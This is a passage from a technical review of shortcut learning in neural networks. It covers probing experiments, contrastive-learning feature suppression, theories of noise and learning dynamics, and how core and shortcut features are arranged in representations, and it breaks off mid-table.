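Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, built an image dataset called Trifeature. Each picture shows one of ten shapes, in one of ten textures and one of ten colours, at a random position and angle. The dataset has 100 pictures of every combination, so they could choose how often any two features agreed in a training set. They trained two standard image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, and then fitted linear probes for each feature on pictures where shape, texture and colour were unrelated. They also fitted probes to the untrained networks.

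Even before training, a probe could read colour perfectly from AlexNet's last convolutional layer, shape less well and texture least well. A single pixel of the object is enough to show its colour, whereas shape depends on a larger area.

Next, Hermann and Lampinen trained networks on pictures in which two features always agreed. For instance, every triangle might be red, so either shape or colour was enough to predict the label. After training, colour was much more readable than shape, and shape more readable than texture, the same order as in the untrained networks. Training sometimes made the less readable feature harder to read than it had been before, even though that feature predicted the label perfectly. In ResNet-50, this happened to shape in the representation that the last layer receives. In many cases, a probe could still partly recover the suppressed feature.

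The outcome was different when only one feature predicted the label perfectly. Hermann and Lampinen varied how often a second feature agreed with it, from 10% of the pictures (chance) to 90%. The feature that defined the label always became more readable than in the untrained network. The other feature usually stayed level or became less readable, but at 90% agreement it became slightly more readable. A shortcut that was right 90% of the time therefore did not suppress the core feature. This fits the Dominoes results, where the core feature stayed readable at 95% and 99%.

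### An easy feature against a more reliable one

In the picture experiments, the core feature predicted the label perfectly. Hermann and Lampinen also tested a core feature that was sometimes wrong but still more reliable than the shortcut. Each input was a string of 32 zeros and ones. The first 16 digits contained an easy feature, which a single linear layer can compute. The other 16 contained a hard feature, the XOR of two digits, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. Neither digit alone carries any information about the XOR, so no weighted sum of the digits can compute it.

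The hard feature matched the label in 90% of the examples, and the researchers varied the easy feature's match rate from 50% to 100%. They trained a five-layer network on 256 examples, then measured its reliance on each feature with test data in which only that feature predicted the label.

When the easy feature was close to useless, the network relied on the hard one. But by the time the easy feature matched the label in 80% of examples, the network already relied on it more, even though the hard feature matched in 90%. This lowers accuracy. The two features err independently, so only the hard feature is right in 18% of examples, and only the easy one in 8%. Always following the hard feature is the most accurate strategy, at 90%.

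Probes on the last hidden layer recovered the easy feature fairly well even when it did not predict the label, but they recovered the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it. In Waterbirds, by contrast, the type of bird could still be decoded from a network that relied on the background.

Hermann and Lampinen fitted small neural networks as probes, using 2,048 examples, to check whether the hard feature had survived in a form that a linear probe cannot decode. These did only slightly better than linear probes fitted to the same examples, and their accuracy also dropped steeply as the easy feature became more reliable. A linear probe could still recover the value of a single input about 80% of the time, even when the feature it belonged to was useless. That accuracy is too low to recover an XOR reliably, because a probe that recovers each of two inputs with 80% accuracy and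 independent errors gets their XOR right only 68% of the time.

Someone who stops training early could wrongly conclude that a network is unable to learn a hard feature. In one run, the easy feature agreed with the label 65% of the time. Before training, a probe could decode the easy feature with about 75% accuracy, but its accuracy on the hard feature was at chance. The network first learned to use the easy feature, then relied on it less as it learned the hard one.

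### How availability trades off against predictivity

XOR is harder than a linear feature, but the comparison offers no way to adjust the gap. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, made it adjustable. They distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how often it gives the right label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. In their artificial data, a core value z_c and a shortcut value z_s each predict the label by their sign. The input is a list of 100 numbers:

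x = α_c z_c w_c + α_s z_s w_s

Here w_c and w_s are random directions, and α_c and α_s set how strongly each value appears in the input. Raising α_s makes the shortcut more available without making it more predictive.

Some reliance on the shortcut is correct, because the shortcut can carry information that the core feature lacks. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured "shortcut bias", the network's reliance on the shortcut minus that of the statistically best classifier, on a scale from −1 to 1. The core feature predicted the correct label 90% of the time. When the shortcut was equally predictive but more available, networks relied on it too much. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they favoured it even when it was less predictive than the core feature. Deeper networks had a larger bias. Linear networks had relatively little, but a single hidden layer of ReLU units was enough to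 produce a bias.

They also derived the bias mathematically for very wide networks with one hidden layer. In a linear network, the predictions are equally sensitive to the scaling of both features. In a ReLU network, the predictions are more sensitive to feature 1 when this quantity is positive, and to feature 2 when it is negative:

a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²

Here a is a feature's scale, and μ, the distance of each class's average from zero, determines how predictive the feature is. The network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product of a and μ. Accuracies of 90% and 85% correspond to μ of about 1.28 and 1.04, so by this formula, the network favors the less predictive feature once its scale is about a quarter larger than the other's. The theorem gives the direction of the bias but doesn't estimate its size well. It uses an approximation to the ReLU network, and the two sensitivities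 first differ in their ninth derivatives.

Size is one source of a feature's availability in pictures. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours each predicted the label, and ResNet-18 favoured the larger object even when its colour was less predictive. On Waterbirds, they kept the bird 99% predictive. As they made the background more predictive, accuracy on mismatched pictures fell much faster than it would for the best classifier. Enlarging the birds, or removing patches or colour from the background, made the networks better at classifying birds.

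These experiments help explain which feature a network uses, but they do not show whether it still stores the other one. For example, the two-entry classifier with score c + 2s would show a strong shortcut bias despite storing c exactly. Probes provide the evidence that the other feature can also disappear from the representation.

### Feature suppression without labels

Probing has shown the most severe losses of core features in contrastive learning, which trains feature extractors without labels. The network learns to give similar representations to two altered copies of the same picture, such as two different crops, and dissimilar representations to different pictures. Any feature the two copies share can help to match them, and no label favours the feature that a later user will need.

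Chen, Luo and Li (2020) tested this in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* by placing two handwritten digits on a canvas. One digit was always 20 pixels wide, and the other ranged from 20 to 80. They trained a ResNet-18 with SimCLR, a widely used contrastive method, and then fitted linear classifiers to its representation.

| Width of the larger digit | SimCLR, small digit | SimCLR, larger digit | Supervised training, small digit | Untrained network, small digit |
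|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 98.7% | 98.7% | 99.1% | 16.5% |
| 40 pixels | 98.3% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 16.6% |
| 50 pixels | 87.5% | 99.0% | 99.2% | 16.6% |
| 60 pixels | 24.9% | 99.1% | 99.1% | 16.6% |
| 80 pixels | 20.3% | 99.4% | 99.0% | 16.5% |

The small digit never changed, but once its neighbour was three times as wide, the representation held little more information about the small digit than an untrained network's did. With supervised training on the same pictures, both digits could still be read from the representation.

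Chen and colleagues also added channels containing a random number to ordinary pictures, using the same number for both copies of a picture. A few random bits were enough to ruin the features learned from the picture itself. The network was trained to match the copies, which helps explain the damage. Ten random bits have 1,024 possible values, so in a batch of about 1,000 pictures the network can nearly identify the matching copy from those bits alone and gains little by learning anything else. The random bits did far less damage to a variational autoencoder, which is trained to reconstruct its input.

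Optimising the contrastive loss better does not stop networks from suppressing features. Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, define a feature as suppressed if changing its value leaves the distribution of representations unchanged. They proved that, under idealised conditions, a network can reach the lowest possible contrastive loss whether it suppresses a given feature or fully distinguishes its values. When they trained 33 networks on Trifeature with different settings, those with lower loss tended to be better at colour but worse at shape and texture.

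Robinson and colleagues could choose which features the network learned less well by changing the loss's "temperature". Lowering it gives more weight to pairs of pictures that are hard for the network to tell apart, which made shape and texture more readable but colour less so. They avoided this trade-off by altering the representations during training to remove the features the network was currently using to match copies. All three features then became more readable. On real photographs the gain was modest, and accuracy on a 100-class part of ImageNet rose from 80.4% to 81.1%.

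A network can also learn a feature and then lose it. In *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) studied a contrastive method that uses labels to bring together all examples of a class. In their example, the classes are dogs and cats, and each has fluffy and non-fluffy members. They proved that some solutions with the lowest loss let a linear classifier detect fluffiness almost perfectly, but that in the lowest-loss solution with the smallest weights, no linear classifier can do better than 50%. In a simulation, the four kinds of animal were clearly separated after 45 passes through the data, but with further training the fluffy and non-fluffy members of each class merged. Xue and colleagues attribute this to gradient descent's tendency towards simpler solutions. They also showed that contrastive learning without labels can suppress features when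 the representation has too few dimensions, or when altered copies of the training examples preserve irrelevant features better than relevant ones.

The problem may also affect CLIP, a large model trained contrastively on images and captions. *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) links feature suppression to the finding that CLIP represents some images too similarly even though their content differs.

### Feature contamination

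Even a feature uncorrelated with the label can interfere with the core feature. In *Feature Contamination*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) began with CLIP and other pretrained models whose features work well under changed conditions. For each model, they trained a randomly initialized network with the same architecture to reproduce its representations. They then fitted linear classifiers to both networks on ordinary data and tested them on changed data.

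The copies were about as accurate as the originals on ordinary data but much less accurate under changed conditions. On five ImageNet-based test sets, the copies closed only about half of the average robustness gap between standard networks and the originals. Spurious correlations can't easily explain the other half, because any in the original's representations should have affected both the original and its copy.

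Zhang and colleagues propose that this happens because of how ReLU networks learn. In their mathematical model, the background is independent of the label, but its features have a positive average value in the training data. Each hidden unit comes to respond mainly to one class. An update on an example from that class strengthens the unit's weights on everything in the example, including the background. Examples of the other class would cancel the background's contribution, but they rarely activate the unit, so that contribution builds up. In a linear network, both classes contribute and the background cancels out.

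A network can learn a core feature in a form that becomes unreadable when the background changes. Suppose the core feature c is +1 or −1, the background b is always +1 during training, and two hidden units compute ReLU(c + b) and ReLU(−c + b). Their outputs are (2, 0) for the positive class and (0, 2) for the negative class, so a last layer can easily separate the classes. If b becomes −1, both classes produce (0, 0), and no last layer can tell them apart.

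It is less clear how often large networks lose features this completely. Zhang and colleagues fitted their classifiers only on ordinary data, so the copies' lower accuracy could reflect poorly chosen weights as well as lost features. Their test therefore doesn't contradict Rosenfeld and colleagues, who succeeded by fitting last layers on data from the new conditions. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that diverse pretraining keeps background features but arranges them more linearly, which would reduce the interference.

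### Conditions under which the core feature survives

Most of these results are compatible with the evidence for retention once the experimental conditions are taken into account. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a formula that connects three of the conditions: the strength of the correlation, the gap in difficulty and the amount of data. They treat training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. A model p has a total cost of

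L(p) + N × D(p)

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the model, N is the number of training examples and D(p) is the average number of extra bits needed per label because the model predicts imperfectly. A model that uses the core feature becomes cheaper than one that uses the shortcut when

N > (L_core − L_shortcut) / (D_shortcut − D_core)

Suppose the core feature determines the label, so D_core is zero, and takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut. With two equally common classes, a shortcut that is right 95% of the time leaves about 0.29 bits of uncertainty per label, so the core feature gives the shorter total description after about 3,500 examples. At 99%, that takes about 12,400 examples. At 100%, the shortcut leaves no uncertainty, so the core feature never gives the shorter description, however much data there is. The 1,000 bits are invented, but the pattern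 resembles the one in Dominoes, where a few mismatched pictures changed the result.

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on coloured digits and found that networks changed features in the order it predicts as the dataset grew. The pictures also contained complicated watermarks that helped predict the label but were specific to the training environments. The theory predicts that with enough data a network will start using the watermarks too, and then fail in new environments.

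The formula describes a choice between whole models, but a real network can use the shortcut and still store the core feature. The formula is therefore better suited to predicting which features a network relies on than which ones a probe can detect.

Some features are too hard to learn even without a competing shortcut. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trained networks to report whether the sum of half the input bits was odd or even, without telling them which half. The task gets harder as the number of bits grows. Simple fully connected networks improved steadily with more data, but transformers, the architecture behind most language models, had trouble with the more complex versions. With a fixed number of training steps, additional examples could even lower the transformers' accuracy, because the models no longer fitted the training data in time. This shows that a feature can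 be missing because training was too short. The comparison between architectures is rough, since the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and used different training settings.

A hard-to-learn feature is most at risk of being suppressed or never learned when an easier one is enough for the task. Difficulty matters less when the task requires the feature. When Lampinen and colleagues trained networks to output an object's colour, texture and shape separately, the networks learned all three. In ResNets, shape accounted for the most variance, although it was the slowest to learn.

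| Condition | Finding | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the correlation | The core feature stays readable when the shortcut agrees with it in up to 99% of Dominoes pictures or 90% of Trifeature pictures. At 100%, the harder feature can lose out. | Kirichenko and colleagues; Hermann and Lampinen |
| Gap in difficulty | When both halves of Dominoes always match, training still improves the readability of sevens and nines, but not of clothes or vehicles. | Kirichenko and colleagues |
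| Amount of data | With more data, networks move from a simple shortcut to a more complex core feature, and may later move on to complex shortcuts. | Marty and colleagues |
| Pretraining | ImageNet features make the birds in Waterbirds readable, but training on its 4,795 pictures alone does not. | Kirichenko and colleagues |
| Whether the feature is linear in the input | A linear feature stays readable even when it is useless. An XOR feature is reliably readable only when the network uses it. | Hermann and Lampinen |
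| Whether training uses labels | Without labels, a large digit can make a small one almost unreadable. With labels, both stay readable. | Chen and colleagues |

In the XOR experiment, which looks like an exception, the network lost the core feature even though the shortcut was right only 80% of the time. The core feature was nonlinear and sometimes wrong, the network had no pretraining, and there were only 256 examples. All of these conditions were unfavourable, and the experiment does not show which was decisive. Waterbirds with a pretrained network is nearly the opposite case.

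Networks may also keep more than the output tests suggest. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returns to Shah and colleagues' stacked pictures, where swapping the photographs had no effect on the output. It examines the strongest components of the trained weights and finds that networks generally respond to the photograph. A network can respond to the photograph without being able to tell a car from a truck, though, and Kirichenko and colleagues' probes showed little sign of that ability when the halves always matched.

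### What a failed probe shows

When a linear probe fails to find the core feature, the feature may be absent or stored nonlinearly, as c is in the representation made up of s and c × s. A nonlinear probe can detect a nonlinearly stored feature, but it needs enough data to learn the right combination.

A feature can also be linearly readable but account for too little of the representation's variance for a probe to learn it from the available examples. Lampinen and colleagues found that features present in only 10% of the training examples accounted for less variance than equally difficult features present in half of them. A probe trained on a 2,048-entry representation with only a few hundred balanced examples has more weights than examples, so it can fit them using irrelevant variation and miss a weak feature. If accuracy on new examples keeps rising as the probe is trained on more data,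 a likely explanation is that the feature is present but weak.

A probe's result also depends on the layer it reads, because a feature may be readable in a middle layer but not in the last one. In Hermann and Lampinen's untrained AlexNet, all three features became harder to read over the final layers. A network may therefore still contain a feature that a probe cannot read from the last representation. But if that probe fails, refitting the last layer in the same way, on the same examples, will not repair the classifier.

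## Why training learns both and still relies on the shortcut

A network trained on Waterbirds usually keeps features for both the bird and the background, partly because two imperfect clues with independent errors predict better together than either does alone.

Minimising the average loss favours a mixture of core and shortcut features, just as averaging two thermometer readings can be slightly more accurate than using the better thermometer alone. If the thermometers have independent errors with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.3 degrees, the better one has an error variance of 0.01. An average that gives it 90% of the weight has an error variance of 0.009.

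### How noise sets the mixture

Ye and colleagues turned this intuition into a mathematical model. The label y is a number, and the input has a core part x₁ and a shortcut part x₂:

y = x₁β + ε_core

x₂ = yγ + ε_spu during training, and x₂ = ε_spu at test time

Here β and γ are fixed unit vectors, and the two ε terms are independent noise with variances η_core² and η_spu². The shortcut is a noisy copy of the label during training, but contains only the noise at test time. The network computes xWb, where W is the feature extractor and b is the last layer, and training minimises half the squared error.

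Each part of the input gives an estimate of y. If the network puts weight a on the core estimate and 1 − a on the shortcut estimate, the error variance is a²η_core² + (1 − a)²η_spu². This is smallest when the core weight is

α = η_spu² / (η_core² + η_spu²)

and the training loss is then

η_core² η_spu² / (2(η_core² + η_spu²))

With η_core = 0.1 and η_spu = 0.3, α is 0.9 and the loss is 0.0045. The core feature alone would give a loss of 0.005, and the shortcut alone 0.045. Training therefore uses both features and gives more weight to the less noisy one.

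At test time, a new last layer has to divide this mixture by α to restore the core signal, which also magnifies the shortcut's noise. The resulting error is 1 + η_core²/η_spu² times the best achievable error, which is η_core²/2. Theorem 1 of Ye and colleagues turns this into a guarantee. If the core feature is less noisy than the shortcut, then after training for time t and refitting the last layer,

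test loss ≤ (1 + η_core²/η_spu²) × optimum + O(1/t)

where the last term shrinks towards zero as training continues. With noise levels of 0.1 and 0.3, the limit is at most about 1.11 times the optimum, so refitting the last layer works almost perfectly.

Theorem 2 covers the opposite case, where the core feature is noisier. After unlimited training,

test loss / optimum ≥ 1 + (η_core² / 2η_spu²) × min(1, κ)

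κ = 1 / (2η_spu² ‖Σ⁻¹‖ ‖W₁†‖²)

If the two noise levels swap values, α falls to 0.1 and the lower bound can reach 5.5 times the optimum. Dividing the optimum by α multiplies it by 10, so when κ is at least 1, the true figure is between 5.5 and 10 times the optimum.

A small κ weakens the bound. Σ is the covariance of the core inputs, W₁ is the part of the trained feature extractor that acts on them, and W₁† is its pseudo-inverse. κ is small when the norm of W₁† is large, which happens when some combination of the representation's entries contains hardly any core signal. If that combination consists mostly of the shortcut, a new last layer may be able to use it to subtract the shortcut's noise from the other entries, so a large error is no longer guaranteed. With κ = 0.1, for example, the bound falls from 5.5 to 1.45. Since κ depends on the trained weights, the theorem can't be used to predict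 the size of the error before training.

The proofs assume a linear network, unlimited data and an infinitely small learning rate. They also assume that the core signal lies along directions in which the input varies more than the noise.

### Adding noise to real pictures

To test the theory on ordinary networks, Ye and colleagues mislabelled between 0% and 20% of the photographs in Dominoes (the core feature) and, separately, between 0% and 20% of the digits (the shortcut). They then joined photographs and digits that had the same label, correct or not. For each of the 25 combinations of error rates, they trained a ResNet-18 that had been pretrained on ImageNet. They then refitted the last layer on pictures with randomly chosen digits and measured its accuracy against the correct labels.

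When the photographs were less noisy than the digits, training on Dominoes raised the refitted classifier's accuracy at recognising the photographs by 6.7 points compared with the pretrained features. As the photographs became noisier or the digits cleaner, the gain shrank, and eventually accuracy was 12 points lower than with the pretrained features.

The researchers also flipped labels in Waterbirds and CelebA while keeping the shortcut's noise at about 5% and 6%, respectively. For CelebA, they first removed most of the dark-haired women to make gender a stronger shortcut.

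| Dataset | Core noise | Pretrained features, new last layer | Features after standard training, new last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0% | 93.2% | 95.0% |
| Waterbirds | 6% | 93.0% | 90.8% |
| Waterbirds | 10% | 93.1% | 87.6% |
| CelebA | 0% | 92.5% | 95.0% |
| CelebA | 10% | 91.9% | 92.4% |

These are worst-group accuracies over two groups, one for each value of the shortcut, so they are not comparable with the four-group figures elsewhere. The pretrained features serve as a control because their last layer was fitted to equally noisy labels. Their accuracy on Waterbirds hardly changes, so the drop from 95.0% to 87.6% must come mainly from how training changed the features.

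Waterbirds fits the theory well, since training becomes harmful once the core noise reaches 6%, just above the shortcut's 5%. On CelebA, which fits less well, training still helps slightly at 10% core noise, even though the shortcut is less noisy. Comparing noise levels therefore predicts the direction of the change better than the exact point at which training becomes harmful.

The theory also doesn't explain why real networks rely on the background in the ordinary Waterbirds data. In that data, the species determines the label without error, so η_core is 0 and α is 1, and a linear network with unlimited data would end up ignoring the background. The reliance must therefore come from something the theory leaves out, such as the difficulty of the core feature or the limits on data and training time.

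### How a shortcut delays the core feature

In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) designed artificial tasks that let them set the difficulty of each feature. Each input is a list of +1s and −1s. A core function of some of these values gives the label, and an easier function of other values acts as the shortcut. The two functions agree on a chosen fraction p of the training examples.

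The experiments used two families of functions, parities and staircases. A parity function multiplies its inputs together. Changing any one input reverses the answer, so knowing only some of the inputs does not help, and the difficulty of learning the function grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A staircase function adds up products of increasing length, such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, and outputs whether the total is at least zero. x₁ alone partly predicts the answer, and learning each term makes the next one easier to learn. Staircase functions are easier to learn than parities of the same length, and their learning curves look more like those on real data.

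The researchers trained a network with 100 hidden units on a constant supply of new examples. They measured how long the network's answers took to reach a correlation of 0.95 with the core function on balanced data, which corresponds to 97.5% accuracy. Simpler shortcuts generally caused longer delays, but even a shortcut almost as complex as the core feature slowed learning considerably. Raising p made little difference up to about 0.8, but training time rose sharply beyond that. Even when the shortcut agreed with the label in 99% of examples, the network eventually learned the core function perfectly.

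With a fixed dataset, the delay can leave the core feature permanently less well learned. When the network had only 20,000 examples of a parity task, many runs ended with a low correlation with the core feature. Qiu and colleagues found a similar loss in a harder version of Dominoes, where the core feature was cat or dog and the shortcut was car or truck. A network trained without the shortcut correlation reached about 85% accuracy on balanced data. When the shortcut matched the label 95% of the time, accuracy fell to about 69%, and refitting the last layer raised it only to about 78%. The original last layer therefore caused just over half of the loss, and most of the rest probably came from features the network had learned less well.

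Pretraining largely removed the delay on the ordinary Dominoes pictures. Neither the difficulty of the shortcut nor the strength of its correlation affected pretrained networks much, presumably because they already had features for cars and trucks.

### The first steps of training

A theorem by Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, gives a condition for the shortcut to get ahead. They assign the core feature a strength β_c and the shortcut a strength β_s, which determine how strongly the network responds to each. At the start of training, the contributions of the two features to the score grow at these average rates:

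core: β_c / 2

shortcut: β_s(2p − 1) / 2

The factor 2p − 1 appears because the groups disagree about the shortcut. Majority examples, a share p of the data, increase its weight, while minority examples, a share 1 − p, reduce it. All examples increase the weight of the core feature. The shortcut therefore grows faster when

β_s(2p − 1) > β_c

When 95% of the examples match, as in Waterbirds, the shortcut has to be only about 11% stronger than the core feature to gain an advantage. At 75%, it has to be twice as strong, and at 50% it has no advantage however strong it is. Qiu and colleagues found the same factor when they calculated the first gradient for two parity functions.

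When the condition holds, the average score of every minority example initially moves towards the wrong class. For some time, the loss on these examples is above log 2 (about 0.69), which is worse than guessing with a probability of one half for each class. In a more detailed version of the theorem, each example has its own feature strengths, and the score of a minority example with an obvious bird and a faint background can improve from the start.

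Fazla and Hashemi also trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and measured its scores for landbirds on land, using the whole picture, only the bird, or only the background. The background-only scores settled much sooner than the bird-only scores. This fits the theorem but doesn't test its condition, because they didn't independently measure the two strengths. They did confirm the condition in a simulation with a linear model that satisfied their assumptions.

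The theorem applies to extremely wide networks, in a mathematical limit called the neural tangent kernel regime. It assumes that separate parts of the network process the core feature and the shortcut. It covers only the beginning of training and does not determine how long the shortcut's lead lasts.

### Gradient starvation

Once a network has learned the shortcut, the majority examples contribute little to further learning. With cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, each example changes the weights in proportion to 1 minus the probability the network gives the correct label. This factor falls from 0.5 to 0.05 when the shortcut raises that probability from 50% to 95%, even if the network has learned nothing about the core feature.

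*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation and describes how the most frequent features in a class slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) illustrates it with two crescent-shaped clouds of points on a plane. When a straight line could not separate the two classes, a small network used both coordinates and learned a curved boundary. The researchers then moved the clouds slightly apart, so that the horizontal coordinate alone could separate them by a narrow gap. The network now used only that coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training, a different optimiser and several common forms of regularisation did not change this.

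They define starvation by asking what would happen if one feature were stronger. If z₂* is the network's response to feature 2 at the end of training and s₁ is the strength of feature 1, then feature 1 starves feature 2 when

dz₂* / ds₁² < 0

Strengthening feature 1 would weaken the final response to feature 2. They prove this for two features when feature 1 is stronger and the training examples link the two. If each feature belonged to a separate set of examples, learning one would not reduce the gradient for the other.

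This proof also assumes weight decay, a weak link between the features, and the neural tangent kernel regime, where internal features hardly change during training. The theorem therefore describes which features the output responds to, and cannot show whether a feature extractor would learn or lose the core feature. Its "features" are directions calculated from the network and the data, and they need not correspond to things like a bird or a background.

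Pezeshki and colleagues point out that starvation can be helpful, because ignoring weaker features can prevent overfitting if the dominant feature is as reliable at test time as in training.

### Why a few counterexamples keep the core feature alive

Gradient starvation is complete only if the shortcut fits every example. Suppose the shortcut matches the label in 95% of examples and the network has learned to use it as well as possible, giving 95% probability to the class it suggests. Each majority example then has a factor of 0.05 in its gradient, and each minority example has a factor of 0.95. Multiplying these factors by the groups' shares of the data gives 0.0475 for both, so the minority has the same total weight in the gradient as the majority.

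The gradients from the two groups now cancel on the shortcut weight, so it stops changing, but both still increase the weight on the core feature. Qiu and colleagues show that the gradient for the core feature is scaled down to 4p(1 − p) times its value on balanced data.

| Share of examples in which the shortcut matches the label | Gradient for the core feature, relative to balanced data |
|---|---|
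| 50% | 1 |
| 80% | 0.64 |
| 90% | 0.36 |
| 95% | 0.19 |
| 99% | 0.04 |
| 100% | 0 |

At 99%, learning the core feature takes much longer but remains possible, which fits the experiment with unlimited data. At 100%, the gradient disappears as the network's predictions approach certainty. The Dominoes results follow the same pattern. The calculation assumes that the network finishes learning the shortcut before it starts learning the core feature, but Qiu and colleagues found that networks learned both at the same time in the staircase tasks.

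The same model helps explain why a network goes on using the shortcut after it has learned the core feature. Let the core feature add c to the score of the correct class. The shortcut adds s in majority examples and subtracts s in minority examples, so the average loss is proportional to

p log(1 + e^−(c+s)) + (1 − p) log(1 + e^−(c−s))

When p is 95% and c is 0, the best value of s is 2.94. When c is 1, the best s is 2.17, so the shortcut still outweighs the core feature and the network gets every minority example wrong. When c is 2, the best s is 1.75, and the network gets every minority example right. As c grows without limit, the s that minimises Qiu and colleagues' loss approaches 1.47, half its value when c is 0, although they write that it falls to zero.

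The last layer can therefore minimise the average loss and still misclassify the minority groups. This happens when the evidence from the core feature is weak, and that evidence is often weaker for new pictures than for training pictures. On group-balanced data, p is 50% and the best value of s is zero, which is why refitting the last layer on such data helps.

### Margins and memorisation

A standard network usually ends up classifying all its training pictures correctly, including the minority ones. Loss and gradients are then small for every group, but the shortcut keeps its advantage. In 2020, Vaishnavh Nagarajan, Anders Andreassen and Behnam Neyshabur gave two reasons why this happens even in simple tasks where the core feature predicts the label perfectly.

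Their first reason concerns margins. When a linear classifier can separate the training examples, continued training with cross-entropy moves it towards the maximum-margin solution, which has the smallest weights that still give every example a score of at least 1 for the correct class. In a model with very many features, fitting more examples with the core features takes larger weights. The classifier can keep its weights smaller by using the shortcut for the majority and fitting only the few minority examples in some other way.

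A small calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose the core feature is a tenth as large as the shortcut in the representation, so it needs ten times the weight to make the same contribution. The two contributions to a majority example's score are 1 − b from the core feature and b from the shortcut, which add up to the required 1. A minority example gets only 1 − 2b. Suppose the network can make up the missing 2b by memorising each minority example through some detail unique to it. With k minority examples, the sum of the squared weights is

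100(1 − b)² + b² + 4kb²

and it is smallest when b = 100/(101 + 4k). With 10 minority examples, b is about 0.71. The sum is then about 29, compared with 100 for a classifier that uses only the core feature. All the training examples are right, but a new minority example, which the network has not memorised, gets a score of −0.42 and is wrong. With 50 minority examples, memorising becomes more expensive, b falls to 0.33 and new minority examples are right.

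These numbers are invented, but the same thing happens in Waterbirds, where a network can fit every training picture and still fail on new minority examples.

Memorisation may also explain a 2020 finding by Shiori Sagawa and others. When they enlarged networks well beyond the size needed to fit all the training data, average accuracy improved but worst-group accuracy fell, even though they gave minority examples more weight in the loss. They argued that large models tend to learn solutions that require memorising fewer examples. A model that relies on the shortcut has to memorise only the minority examples, whereas one that relies on a noisy core feature has to memorise exceptions in every group.

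Discarding majority examples until the groups were equal in size worked better for large models than giving the minority more weight. The maximum-margin solution helps explain this, because it depends on which examples the classifier must fit, and each one must reach a score of 1 regardless of its weight in the loss. Removing majority examples changes the problem because the shortcut then no longer reduces the amount of memorising. The maximum-margin solution may also partly explain why group DRO lost its advantage when Izmailov and colleagues continued training.

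The second reason Nagarajan and his coauthors gave is that gradient descent is slow to correct an early preference. In their linear model, the ratio of the shortcut's contribution to the core feature's can shrink no faster than about 1/log t, where t is the training time. At that rate, halving the ratio reached after 1,000 steps takes until about step 1,000,000. This agrees with the calculation above, in which s levels off while c keeps growing.

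The margin argument is exact only for linear classifiers. In a deep network, it applies most directly to the last layer, and the feature extractor also changes during training. Sagawa and her coauthors likewise proved their result for a simple linear model and supported it with experiments on Waterbirds and CelebA.

### Where the explanations disagree

Longer training has different effects under these explanations. In the model of Ye and colleagues, longer training brings the network closer to a fixed mixture of the two features, so it can remove the shortcut only if the core feature is free of noise. In the experiments of Qiu and colleagues, which had no label noise, longer training on new examples let the network learn the core feature fully. On the crescent-shaped clouds, longer training did not help because one coordinate was already enough to fit every point. When a large network trains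 repeatedly on the same few minority examples, it may memorise them instead of learning the core feature better.

Researchers also disagree about how network size affects reliance on the shortcut. Sagawa and her coauthors found that larger networks relied on shortcuts more. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a very small network might never learn the core feature because units devoted to the shortcut take up its limited capacity. Both could be right, since a large network can rely on the shortcut and memorise the exceptions.

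The explanations conflict most directly over which feature a network relies on. For Ye and colleagues, it is the less noisy one, and their formula for α does not include difficulty. In the work on learning speed, a network can rely on an easy shortcut for a long time even when the core feature has no noise. Hermann and Lampinen's XOR experiment favours the second view, because the network relied more on an easy feature than on a more reliable hard one. But that network had few training examples, whereas the formula for α assumes unlimited data. In the experiments with flipped labels, the networks were pretrained and already had useful features for the photographs, birds and hair, so difficulty mattered less and noise could have a larger effect.

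## How the two kinds of feature are arranged in the representation

When a network has learned both features, how well a new last layer can use the core feature and ignore the shortcut depends on how the two are arranged in the representation. Each entry of the representation is the output of one neuron. In the simplest arrangement, some neurons carry only the core feature and others only the shortcut, so deleting the shortcut neurons could repair the network.

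Features can also be separable without having neurons of their own. If the two entries are c + s and c − s instead of c and s, both neurons respond to both features, and deleting either neuron leaves a mixture. But weights of (1.5, −0.5) give the score c + 2s, as in the earlier classifier, and weights of (1, 1) give 2c, which ignores the shortcut. This works because the two features lie along different directions in the representation, so a weighted sum can isolate either one even though no single entry does.

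### Scores that add up

Kirichenko and colleagues measured separate scores for the bird and the background on Waterbirds and found that they sum to roughly the score of the combined picture. This is evidence that the network represents the two separately. Across the test pictures, the bird's score tracked the combined score more closely than the background's did. They conclude that the network computes the two contributions almost independently and adds them in the last layer.

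This rules out some kinds of interference. If a lake in the picture weakened the network's response to the bird's bill, the combined score would differ from the sum of the parts. But the score is only one weighted sum of 2,048 entries, so we can learn little about individual neurons from it. For example, if two neurons had the values c + s and c − s, the scores would still add up, even though both neurons mix the core feature c with the shortcut feature s.

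### Core and shortcut neurons

Qiu and colleagues examined the neurons in networks trained on artificial tasks. The core and shortcut functions in these tasks use different inputs, so a hidden neuron's weights show which function it serves. Some neurons developed large weights on the shortcut inputs early in training and kept them. Other neurons, which had not done this, later learned the core function. In a four-layer network this division held across layers, with core neurons taking their input mainly from core neurons in the layer below.

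Images have no such labelled inputs, so Qiu and colleagues fitted two new last layers to the same frozen representation, one to predict the core feature and one to predict the shortcut. They then counted the neurons that each layer weighted above a threshold.

| Dataset | Neurons used for the core feature | Neurons used for the shortcut | Neurons used for both |
|---|---|---|---|
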